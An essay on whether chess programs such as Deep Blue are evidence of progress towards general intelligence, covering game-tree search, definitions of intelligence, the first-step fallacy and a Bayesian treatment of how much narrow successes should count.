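# From Chess Programs to General Intelligence: Is the Extrapolation Valid, and How Do Machines Compare with Evolved Organisms?

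## What chess programs do and what is extrapolated from them

Computer chess, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), took shape around 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon published a method for programming a machine to play. Its most famous success came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. From the beginning, researchers thought that if a machine could master chess, machines that could do everything else the mind does might not be far off. According to Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Herbert Simon forecast in a 1958 speech written with his colleague Allen Newell that in "a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people apply their minds.

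Critics have long called this inference a fallacy. Some also argue that insects, bacteria and even viruses cope with a changing world in a way that no machine does. Much of the dispute is about how far narrow AI is from general intelligence. Narrow AI, of which chess programs are the textbook example, performs one task or a small set of related tasks and is useless for others. General intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, including unfamiliar ones.

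### How a program picks a move

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) starts from the fact that chess has no dice and no hidden cards, so every position is in principle a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. A machine could find out which by listing every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until all the games have ended. This branching structure is called the game tree. By working backwards from the finished games, the machine could label every earlier position and play perfectly. But with about 30 legal moves in a position and games of 40 moves a side, Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

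A practical program therefore looks a few half-moves ahead (a half-move, or ply, is one move by one side) and stops. In most of the positions where it stops, the game is unfinished, so the program scores them with an evaluation function. Shannon's example adds up White's pieces at 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with 200 for the king so that losing it outweighs everything else. It takes off half a point for each pawn with one of three standard weaknesses, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and subtracts Black's total, calculated the same way. A positive result favours White. Shannon called the smaller coefficients rough estimates.

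A procedure called minimax then carries those numbers back to the present position. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. Black wants a low number, so each White move is worth only the lowest of its three outcomes. Those minimums are +1, −7 and −6. White wants a high number, so White plays the move worth +1. A deeper search alternates between taking the lowest and the highest number all the way up the tree. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a history of the subject, notes that only the evaluation function requires any real knowledge of the game.

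The tree still grows fast. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, puts the average at about 35 moves per position, so six half-moves lead to about 1.8 billion (35⁶) final positions. A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips most of them without changing the answer.

Shannon's nine positions show how this works. Suppose the program has found that White's first move is worth +1, and the first reply it evaluates to the second move is worth −7. It can skip the other two replies, because Black can hold White to −7 or worse after the second move, while White can get +1 by playing the first. If the reply worth −6 also comes up first under the third move, the program can skip two more positions, so it evaluates five instead of nine. Alpha and beta are the two running bounds, one for each side, that make these cuts possible.

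The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it always happens to try the best one first, the number of final positions falls to W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1, where W is the number of moves per position, D is the number of half-moves, and the brackets round up and down. Marsland credits the proof to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore. Three moves and two half-moves give 5, as above. With 35 moves the figures are these:

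| Half-moves ahead | Final positions, no pruning | Final positions, ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.25 trillion | 3,001,249 |

Pruning can roughly halve the exponent in the number of positions a program must search, so the program can look up to twice as far ahead with about the same work. Real programs get only part of this benefit, because the full benefit requires examining the best moves first, and a program can't always know which moves are best before it searches.

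Chess programs have one weakness that faster machines do not remove. Suppose the search stops just after White's queen has taken Black's. The evaluation function scores White as a queen ahead, although Black will recapture on the next move. Shannon proposed evaluating only quiet positions, with no exchange in progress. That helps, but the program still cannot detect a disaster one half-move past the search limit, a problem programmers call the horizon effect.

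### Deep Blue

Deep Blue used this method on a very large scale. According to Ensmenger, it had 480 chips built for chess, 16 on each of its 30 processors, and evaluated 200 million positions a second. At that speed, a full search to eight half-moves would take about three hours, counting only the final positions. With ideal pruning, the same search would take a fraction of a second, and a search to twelve half-moves would take about eighteen seconds. On average, Deep Blue searched six to eight full moves ahead.

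On 11 May 1997 Kasparov resigned the sixth and last game after 19 moves and lost the match to the machine by a single point. He had led the world rankings for about a decade. The jacket of a book by the computer scientist Monty Newborn ranked the machine's victory above the Wright brothers' first flight and the Moon landing.

Others drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Shannon had written in 1950 that a skilful chess machine would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow the meaning of "thinking". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1979 had expected that winning at chess would take general intelligence, chose the narrower meaning. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said of Deep Blue, and compared its play to flying without flapping one's wings. IBM dismantled Deep Blue soon after the match, before it had played enough games to earn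 an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength used to calculate the expected score between two players.

### Why researchers chose chess

Researchers chose chess partly for practical reasons. Shannon listed four: the rules and the goal are exact, the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, people generally agree that skilful play takes thought, and a board of separate squares suits a digital machine. Researchers also had few alternatives, because early computers had almost no way to sense the world or act on it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* that this pushed them towards problems with typed input and printed output.

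The larger reason was that Newell, Simon and their colleague Clifford Shaw thought whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They also insisted that the machine should find good moves for the right reasons, by steps like those of a human player, since winning alone would prove little.

A comparison with genetics gave the choice of chess scientific respectability. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, under pressure to justify the expensive computer time spent on correspondence chess, called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. *Drosophila* is a fast-breeding fruit fly from which geneticists learned rules that also hold for other organisms. *Skill in Chess* (Simon and Chase, 1973) put the analogy into print, but applied it to psychology, with chess as a standard task for studying how people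 think. The AI version is a stronger claim because it implies that what researchers learn from chess programs will also hold for machines doing other tasks.

Ensmenger's history describes how that promise went wrong. Shannon had described two kinds of program. Type A searches every line to a fixed depth, while Type B follows only promising lines, as a master does. One master observed by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot looked at 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon preferred Type B because he expected Type A to be slow and weak. But Type A was easy to write and hard to break, and it got stronger with every new generation of hardware, while tournaments and ratings made each gain visible. After a Type A program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B. Marsland describes a late test of that choice. In 1980 Belle,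 a deep searcher running on special hardware, tied for the world computer championship with Chaos, one of the last selective programs, then beat it convincingly in the play-off.

The choice of chess as the problem, and of winning as the measure of success, steered research towards deep search. Ensmenger argues that this drew effort away from methods with wider use. John McCarthy, who named AI and had himself backed an early chess program, made a similar complaint in 1997. He wrote that if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". The shift towards deep search is well documented, but Ensmenger has no way to establish whether the neglected approaches would have led further.

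### Two ways to say what general intelligence is

Whether chess is a step towards general intelligence depends on what general intelligence is. Two definitions recur in the dispute, and Deep Blue falls short of each for a different reason.

The first comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they condensed a large collection of older definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula. An agent, π, is anything that receives observations and rewards and answers with actions. An environment, μ, is whatever supplies the observations and rewards, such as a game of chess that pays out for a win. The agent's score in one environment, V(π, μ), is the total reward one would expect it to collect there, with a ceiling of 1. The complexity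 of the environment, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. In words: take the agent's score in each environment, multiply it by a weight that halves with every extra bit of description, and add up the results. Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward Occam's razor, the habit of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

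Deep Blue scores close to zero on this measure. Even if a thousand bits are enough to describe chess and an opponent, a perfect record at chess adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, to the total. Any other single rich environment, including medicine, also adds almost nothing, so Υ is a poor guide to how useful a system is. An agent gets a high score by doing reasonably well in very many environments that nobody has explained to it. Legg and Hutter pointed out that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it.

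Nobody can calculate Υ for a real machine, because its original definition covers infinitely many environments and no program can compute K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as purely theoretical and offers a workable approximation. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) instead considers smaller sets of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses Υ as a candidate definition covering every kind of intelligence.

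In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence unless one knows what produced it. An engineer can get a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge and its experience. If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's account.

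Chess fooled people because we can fairly infer intelligence from a human's skill at it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using a general ability to learn that would have worked for many other things. Deep Blue's skill is instead evidence of the intelligence of the engineers who built it.

Systems with similar skill can differ greatly in efficiency. Chollet's test, ARC, uses abstract puzzles that are easy for people and meant to be unsolvable by memorization. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts on the test, found systems of similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The latest version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts a system into a game-like environment it has never seen and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. *Definitional alignment before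 capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that a test built from one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class.

Legg and Hutter's definition, like Chollet's, rewards fast learning, because their agent also starts out ignorant of its environment. But their measure, Υ, does not adjust for the knowledge, data or computing power that went into an agent, and Chollet thinks that adjustment matters most.

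Chollet also ranks systems by how much novelty they can handle. Programs at the lowest level face no uncertainty, such as one that plays noughts and crosses from a complete list of positions. Systems at the second level, which Chollet calls "robustness", handle new examples of a familiar task. Those at the third level handle a whole field of activity, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and those at the top handle entirely new kinds of task. People who compare machines with organisms use "robustness" more broadly, to mean continuing to perform when conditions change, inputs are unusual, parts fail or an opponent looks for weaknesses.

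### Designed, trained and evolved systems

The word "machine" covers systems with very different origins, and the difference matters for what one can extrapolate from them.

In a designed system, people specify the behaviour. Shannon's chess program is a pure example. Shannon wrote that its main weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes, and that the only way to improve its play was to write a better program. Deep Blue was also mostly a designed system.

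Shannon also sketched a second program that could vary the coefficients in the evaluation function, such as the value of a rook, and keep those that won the most games. People would then decide only the form of the function and the rule for adjusting it. This would be a trained system, in which automatic adjustment to data or reward produces the behaviour within a structure that people chose. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is a trained system. So is a language model, a neural network that its makers train first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions, reason and act.

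People disagree about how much of a trained system's success to credit to the people behind it. Roitblat lists what people contribute to a language model, including the training data, the number and type of layers, the training task, the measure of progress and the prompt, and credits the machine only with adjusting its parameters. The list is fair, but this division gives the machine too little credit, because nearly all of the difference between a trained network and a useless one with the same layout lies in the parameters, which no person wrote.

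An evolved organism is a living thing, or a virus, whose traits were shaped by mutation and natural selection. Nobody chose its structure or set it a goal. Chollet's distinction between two abilities helps in comparing it with the other two. The first is handling situations that are new to a system but that its developer foresaw, and the second, which is harder, is handling situations that neither had met. If we treat evolution as the developer, people clearly have the second ability, since they deal with things that no ancestor encountered, such as chess.

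### Three inferences

People who argue from chess to general intelligence usually make three separate inferences at once, and each can fail while the others hold.

One extrapolation is from one ability to others: a system plays chess well, so it can reason well about other things, or soon will. This inference has some support among people, since those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a correlation that the psychologist Charles Spearman named the g-factor. Deep Blue could not have coped even with altered chess, so the inference is not safe for machines in general. But a single designed system cannot show that it fails for all machines. Whether trained systems exhibit transfer, in which learning one task improves performance on another, is an empirical question.

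Another inference is that the method used for chess will work on other problems. Shannon hoped that chess would serve as a "wedge" for opening up problems such as translation, logical deduction, telephone routing and the orchestration of melodies. This hope depends on whether other people can apply the same technique elsewhere, so Deep Blue's inability to do anything else doesn't count against it. Tree search has a mixed record on this test. Brooks reports that it spread from games to almost all the early experiments in AI and became a basic tool of computer science. But it needs a definite set of moves and a way to recognize success, and Roitblat observes that many natural problems have neither. With climate change, for example, most of the work is deciding what the problem is. Critics use the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating an early success as proof that the same path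 leads to the final goal.

The last inference is from past progress to a date for future progress. Such forecasts were easy to make in chess, because anyone could draw a line through the Elo ratings of successive programs and extend it. The trend also had a mechanism behind it. Searching one half-move deeper takes about 35 times as much work without pruning and about six times as much with ideal pruning, so hardware that doubled in speed at regular intervals added depth at a fairly regular pace. Yet Simon and Newell's 1958 forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years was wrong by almost three decades, even though chess has exact rules and an agreed measure of strength. Forecasting a date for general intelligence requires a scale for measuring progress so far, but Elo ratings cover only chess and nobody can compute Υ. It also requires assuming that the method now improving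 can reach general intelligence, which repeats the inference about methods.

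## Conceptual arguments about whether narrow success is a first step

The term "first-step fallacy" goes back to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist who organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952. His work convinced him that machines could translate well only when the material was simple or artificially restricted. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he concluded more generally that getting a computer from not doing something at all to doing it badly is usually much easier than getting it from doing it badly to doing it well. People who see the first step tend to assume that the rest takes only patience and more engineering.

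At a symposium in October 1967, Bar-Hillel planned to argue that a chess program that plays the first six or seven moves well may still play the rest of the game badly. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert of MIT told the same audience that a program by Richard Greenblatt played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel publicly admitted that he seemed to have blundered. Later he went to MIT and played the program himself. It made textbook moves, each within a second or so, until Bar-Hillel lost patience and on the tenth move played something no expert would recommend. The program took about a minute and a half to reply, with a move so bad that he was clearly going to win. Human experts had already worked out the good opening moves, so those moves were no evidence of how the program would play without them.

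The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took over the term in the early 1970s and made the charge more serious. Bar-Hillel thought researchers were underestimating how far they had to go, but Dreyfus questioned whether they had any reason to think they were going in the right direction. He argued that calling something a first step assumes that more steps of the same kind will reach the goal, just as someone climbing a hill might wrongly assume that carrying on will lead to the sky.

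One of Dreyfus's cases was STUDENT, a program that Daniel Bobrow wrote in the early 1960s to solve algebra problems stated in English. STUDENT cut each sentence at words such as "times", "of" and "equals", treated the pieces as unknown quantities and tried to solve the resulting equations. If that failed, it cut the sentences differently and tried again. Bobrow called it a first step towards communicating with computers in natural language. But STUDENT took the phrase "the number of times I went to the movies" to mean "number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Dreyfus argued that it worked only because the sentences in an algebra problem have to produce equations with a solution. Ordinary conversation offers no such check, so a program for conversing in natural language could not rely on one.

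*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the comparison that most people remember, which came from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer. He said that treating narrow success as a first step towards general intelligence was like crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards landing on the Moon. The comparison is a little unfair, because everyone already knows that trees are too short, whereas nobody knew in the 1970s how far a given method of building AI could go. It therefore illustrates the Dreyfus brothers' conclusion without giving a reason for it. The reasons have to come from cases like STUDENT, where one can identify what limits the method.

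### Mitchell's argument in 2021 and her position in 2026

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, listed the first-step fallacy first among four fallacies. In her version, the mistake is to believe that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so that any advance in narrow intelligence is progress toward general intelligence. Her examples of systems that people had hailed as such progress were Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

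Most of her evidence was that AI systems are brittle. The expert systems of the 1980s, which followed rules written by human specialists, often failed in situations the rules didn't cover. The neural networks that came later learned from data instead, but they often learned shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that give the right answer for the wrong reason and stop working when conditions change. Around the same time, she told the mathematician Steven Strogatz about a program that played an Atari game brilliantly until someone moved the paddle up by a couple of pixels, after which it had to relearn the game from scratch.

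All this shows that the systems of 2021 were a long way from general intelligence, but not that there is no continuum between the two. In *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a report on a workshop where Mitchell gave the same argument, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) write more cautiously that a chess computer's intelligence may differ significantly from a person's, and that advances in one may not apply to the other. This claim is easy to accept and is enough to block the inference from chess, though it is compatible with some other narrow success being a real step. At the same workshop David Krakauer, the institute's president, was more willing to call a system intelligent for competence in a narrow field, because he held that intelligence consists of acquiring rules and representations that make problems easier to solve.

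Mitchell's position had shifted by July 2026, when Strogatz interviewed her again for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She said she "never would've dreamed" that training models on huge amounts of human language and images could take AI so far. Strogatz reminded her that she had once said these machines couldn't transfer their brilliance to any other domain. Mitchell replied that the Atari program was different, and that she no longer knew how to talk about transfer when a model has "been trained on everything". A model that has already seen most of written mathematics may not need to transfer anything from one part of it to another.

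Mitchell and Strogatz were discussing a recent result in which an AI model solved the unit distance problem, an old question from the mathematician Paul Erdős, by combining two areas of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried. Mitchell called that creative. She then asked whether it meant that machines were on their way to taking over other fields, or whether it was like Deep Blue's victory in 1997, which did not necessarily lead to advances elsewhere. She left the question open, though she agreed with Strogatz that science is more open-ended than mathematics. Because the system that solved the Erdős problem was a general-purpose model, people can test directly whether its ability extends to other subjects such as biology, which was not possible with Deep Blue.

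Mitchell still has serious doubts about the breadth of AI's abilities. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she argued that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people but not in AI. She cited a study by Apple researchers, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The total is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. All the models did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

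Mitchell is also sceptical of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal. In *What is AGI*, from the radio programme Science Friday, she called the term ill-defined and said people don't really have general intelligence either, only particular kinds that suit their environments. Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) describes a working group that she and the neuroscientist John Krakauer convened that spring. Its members thought that discussions of AGI often rely on a conception of intelligence that isn't central to the study of natural intelligence. Mitchell herself complained that AI companies break intelligence down into small tasks, while cognitive scientists mean something much broader by it.

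The 2021 argument was that narrow systems are on the wrong continuum. But if not even people have general intelligence, there may be no scale of general intelligence on which to place anything.

### Whether intelligence has a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend that view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the usual picture, in which AI moves up a line from narrow competence to human level and then to superintelligence. Schneider describes today's chatbots as "savant systems", far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Such a system would have to become worse at many tasks to match a normal human profile. People waiting for an AI that behaves just like a person, as a warning that superintelligence is next, may therefore never see one.

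Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but disagree with them about adding up the results into an overall measure. There are very many possible goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count.

Whether a machine or a person ranks higher can depend on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a language model scores 90 out of 100 on written problems and 20 on handling physical objects, while a person scores 60 and 90. If both tasks count equally, the person averages 75 and the model 55. If written problems get 80% of the weight, the model averages 76 and the person 66. Neither weighting is a mistake, and Legg and Hutter's Υ also depends on a choice of weights.

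Excellence at one task, whether chess or an IQ test, is therefore poor evidence of broad ability. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this establishes very little, because the correlation between mental abilities that Spearman found in people need not hold in a system with a completely different structure and history.

But the argument works just as well against sceptics, because an absurd mistake is also a result on one task. Researchers can reliably make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, give the wrong label by altering a photograph in ways no person would notice. Some critics concluded that classifiers have only a superficial grasp of what they label, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the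 data that people can't see. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

This is a good defence against occasional strange failures, but not against frequent failures at the job one wants done. If a robot keeps dropping parcels, its owner doesn't need a theory of intelligence to conclude that it is bad at delivering them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also disagree with Mitchell's 2021 position, although both reject the usual scale. They see no sharp break between narrow and general, because they think every intelligence, including ours, is narrow in some ways and general to some degree. Whether a system "has" general intelligence therefore depends partly on where we draw the line. This helps explain a dispute from the same month, which is less about what the models can do than about what should count as general intelligence.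 Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, approvingly describes a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who hold that human-level machine intelligence has arrived. Their standard requires breadth and depth of ability, but not perfection or universality. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replies that it has arrived only "if we squint", and objects to the assumption that a machine which behaves like a thinking being must be one.

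The writer Kevin Kelly reaches a similar conclusion from biology. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he criticises people for picturing evolution as a ladder from fish to reptiles to mammals to humans, and intelligence as a second ladder that machines are now climbing. A more accurate diagram of evolution, first drawn by David Hillis of the University of Texas, is a disc with the earliest life forms at the centre and every living species on the rim. Humans, cockroaches and bacteria are all equally evolved, because each has come through about three billion years of unbroken reproduction. Kelly thinks intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale either. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody has found a correct order in which to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla.

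Kelly is right to reject the ladder, but the disc shows only how long each lineage has been evolving, not how wide a range of things each can do. People can plainly learn more kinds of task than cockroaches can. The Technium essay adds that a general-purpose mind, like a Swiss army knife, must do each thing worse than a specialist would. Kelly offers this as an engineers' maxim, without measurements to show that it holds for minds.

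People who argue against a single scale tend to overlook that progress towards generality can make sense without one, provided that new abilities don't come at the expense of old ones. If a new system does everything the old one did at least as well, and does some things better, it won't rank lower however the abilities are weighted.

### Replies from people who expect narrow AI to broaden

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected roughly this kind of progress. In a 2005 book that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he predicted that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow" as engineers refined their methods, found new algorithms and combined several methods in one system. He expected programs to cover wider fields and, like people, to have several ways of approaching each problem.

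The Technium reports that Kelly later asked Kurzweil for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially. Kurzweil replied that it grows by levels. Each new level in the hierarchy of abilities takes exponentially more computing power and more complex algorithms, but because those inputs are also growing exponentially, machines reach new levels at a steady rate. He thought that only a few levels remained before machines matched the human neocortex, and he was still comfortable with his date of 2029. Kelly took this as a concession, since it means that exponentially growing inputs produce only steady gains in intelligence. Kurzweil's reply still predicts that machines will match humans, but it depends on there being a countable number of levels, and Kelly says that sort of scale doesn't exist.

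Kurzweil's prediction that AI would broaden has held up well for the field as a whole. Even Schneider writes that chatbots go beyond the calculator-like intelligence of chess and Go programs. But Deep Blue itself never broadened, and the broad systems that came later learned from data instead of searching a game tree. Because researchers keep changing their methods, the field's broadening doesn't support the idea that a particular method will lead to general intelligence.

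The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) gave a different account in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, which holds that a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. Because the world is vast and brains are tiny by comparison, evolution favored tricks that were small enough to fit in a brain and worked in one area, such as judging spatial relations, reading facial expressions or avoiding contagion. On this view, there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and adding more transistors won't produce one. General ability grows as evolution, or an engineer, combines more specialized programs that together cover a larger area, though the collection will always be stupid about some things.

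If Tooby was right, a chess program is a real but very small contribution to general intelligence. Bundling specialists together is a separate problem, and mastering chess does nothing to solve it. The system has to determine when each specialist will help and when it will do harm, exchange information between specialists that store it in different forms, and settle conflicts between them. Tooby encountered this last difficulty halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, where the terror of falling competed with the need to climb to safety.

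Language models count against the stronger part of this view. A single network, trained mainly to predict text, now writes essays, programs computers and does mathematics. It gained these abilities largely through more data and computing power, an approach Tooby said wouldn't work. One could defend him by saying that training fills the network with specialised routines, and that these are the bundle he described. But then one general procedure produced those routines, just as natural selection produced ours.

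Scott Alexander made that distinction the centre of his reply to the sceptics. In 2021 a reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, raised the first-step objection almost in Dreyfus's terms, asking why anyone should assume that all this progress is on a line that ends in general intelligence. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander answered that people confuse a finished strategy with the learning algorithm that produces it. A formula that recommends parole on the basis of a prisoner's crime and age is a finished strategy. It makes no sense to ask that formula to play chess, and nobody expects it to grow into a superintelligence. AlphaZero's learning algorithm, by contrast, played Go against itself an enormous number of times and produced a Go player. That Go player is narrow, but when DeepMind gave the same algorithm chess, it produced a chess player, and it then did the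 same with shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

Alexander accepted that the algorithm was not fully general. It couldn't learn to invent rockets, because a program can't do that by playing against itself and watching its own mistakes, as it can with a board game. But he claimed that learning algorithms would become more general in stages, from one board game to all of them, then to video games, then to skills such as writing and drawing, then to whole careers, and finally to pursuing long-term goals in the world. He thought the path was "pretty straight". Astral Codex Ten also lists three advantages people still had in 2021: bodies that collect experience from the world, the ability to learn from far fewer examples, and a system of motivation and attention that nobody understands very well. Alexander thought the last of these was the most likely to need a real breakthrough, and accepted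 that AI might get stuck there.

Given this distinction, AlphaZero may have taught us something about general methods even though its chess player is useless at everything else. The distinction doesn't support the inference from Deep Blue, which was mostly a designed system. Nor does it show that a method that can learn any board game can learn anything, so each widening on Alexander's list needs its own evidence.

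GPT-3 was an early test of whether the widening was happening. A commenter replying to Mitchell on an online forum objected to her grouping GPT-3 with Deep Blue, because GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples. A user could type in two or three English words with their French equivalents, add another English word, and often get the right French word without retraining the model. Learning from little data is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, so the objection is reasonable under his definition. The commenter also conceded to Mitchell that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the computer game StarCraft, and tasks with very little.

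Mitchell's later remark about models trained on everything suggests that the examples may have shown GPT-3 which task to do without teaching it anything, since it had probably been trained on plenty of French. Even so, GPT-3 did many tasks that nobody had built it to do, unlike Deep Blue.

The same forum reply used Moravec's paradox to argue against Mitchell that if chess and Go were easier for machines than everyone had assumed, mathematics and physics might be too. Another reader objected that chess and Go are finite games on small boards, while mathematics is open-ended. This difference is real, but it no longer looks like a barrier now that the Erdős problem has been solved.

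### How much one success should count

Much of this argument treats a chess victory as something that either counts or doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to ask how much it counts. Let G stand for the claim that a method leads to general intelligence, and C for the fact that the method has succeeded at chess. Then

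P(G | C) = P(C | G) · P(G) / [P(C | G) · P(G) + P(C | not G) · P(not G)]

Here P(G) is the prior, the probability assigned to the claim before the chess result, and P(C | G) is the probability of success at chess if the claim is true.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 methods lead to general intelligence, so that the prior is 10%. Suppose also that 90 of those 100 succeed at chess. Of the other 900, 60%, or 540, also succeed, because chess has exact rules and can be played well using fast search. Of the 630 methods that succeed at chess, then, 90 lead to general intelligence, or about 14%. Success at chess therefore raises the estimate by about four percentage points.

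Now suppose that only 10% of the dead ends can master chess. That leaves 90 dead ends alongside the 90 methods that lead to general intelligence, and the estimate rises to 50%. The machine plays the same chess in both cases, but the estimate is higher in the second because mastering chess rules out more of the dead ends.

The percentages are made up, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. But the calculation explains why intelligent people were wrong about chess. Hofstadter's early belief that winning at chess would take general intelligence amounted to giving dead-end approaches a very low chance of winning. If that had been right, a computer chess champion would have been momentous news, but Deep Blue showed that it was wrong.

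Several successes are stronger evidence than one, but only if they are different enough. Six unrelated successes, each as weak as the one in the first calculation, would raise the estimate from 10% to about 56%. Success at a second board game adds much less than an unrelated success would. Once a learning algorithm has mastered Go, most people will expect it to master chess whether or not the method can extend beyond such games, so success at chess barely helps distinguish the two possibilities.

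The prior matters too. The weak evidence moves someone who starts at 50% to 60%, while the strong evidence moves someone who starts at 1% only to about 8%. Alexander would put the chance of general AI by 2100 at roughly even, while Dreyfus saw no reason to think it was possible. Two people that far apart could agree about everything AlphaZero did and still disagree about whether it was leading to general AI.

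### When an extrapolation is valid

A narrow success supports a wider conclusion to the extent that the success would be surprising if the method went no further. Control experiments are a good way to test this. In the early 1900s, a German horse named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was reading people's faces. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about a modern counterpart, an AI system that could answer questions about scientific diagrams. It could also answer them without the diagrams, because the wording of the questions revealed the answers. Experiments like these show how easily a system could have succeeded without the ability people attributed to it.

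The conditions that made a program succeed on one problem also have to hold in the next. STUDENT needed sentences that could be translated into equations, and AlphaZero needed a game it could play against itself. It was therefore reasonable to extrapolate from Go to chess, which worked, but not from Go to rocket design, at least without some substitute for self-play.

Finally, the method has to carry over to new tasks without people rebuilding it for each one. Papert had boasted that Greenblatt "tamed" his chess computer. After beating the computer, Bar-Hillel replied that Greenblatt was the one who had been trained, since the machine's failures had taught him to write better programs. If a method needs a programmer to rework it for every new problem, its successes are mostly evidence of what the programmer can do.

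Inferring that AI will always fail at something because it fails now is the same mistake in reverse. Methods that eventually succeed also fail at most things early on. Suppose 80% of the methods that lead to general intelligence fail a certain test at an early stage, and so do 95% of the methods that don't. A method given a 10% chance of leading to general intelligence before the test would still have about a 9% chance after failing it. Failure is more informative when it continues after researchers have supplied whatever the method's supporters said was missing, such as more data or faster machines.

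Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, judged that the attempt to build general intelligence had failed, but accepted that this did not prove it impossible. Bar-Hillel was less careful. He was so sure that machines couldn't translate well that he generalised from it to the limits of AI, but by 2021 Mitchell was listing translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Bar-Hillel was right that good opening moves did not show that Greenblatt's program could play chess, but the program's later blunder didn't show that no computer could, and thirty years later one beat the world champion.

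## What the history of evolution is taken to show

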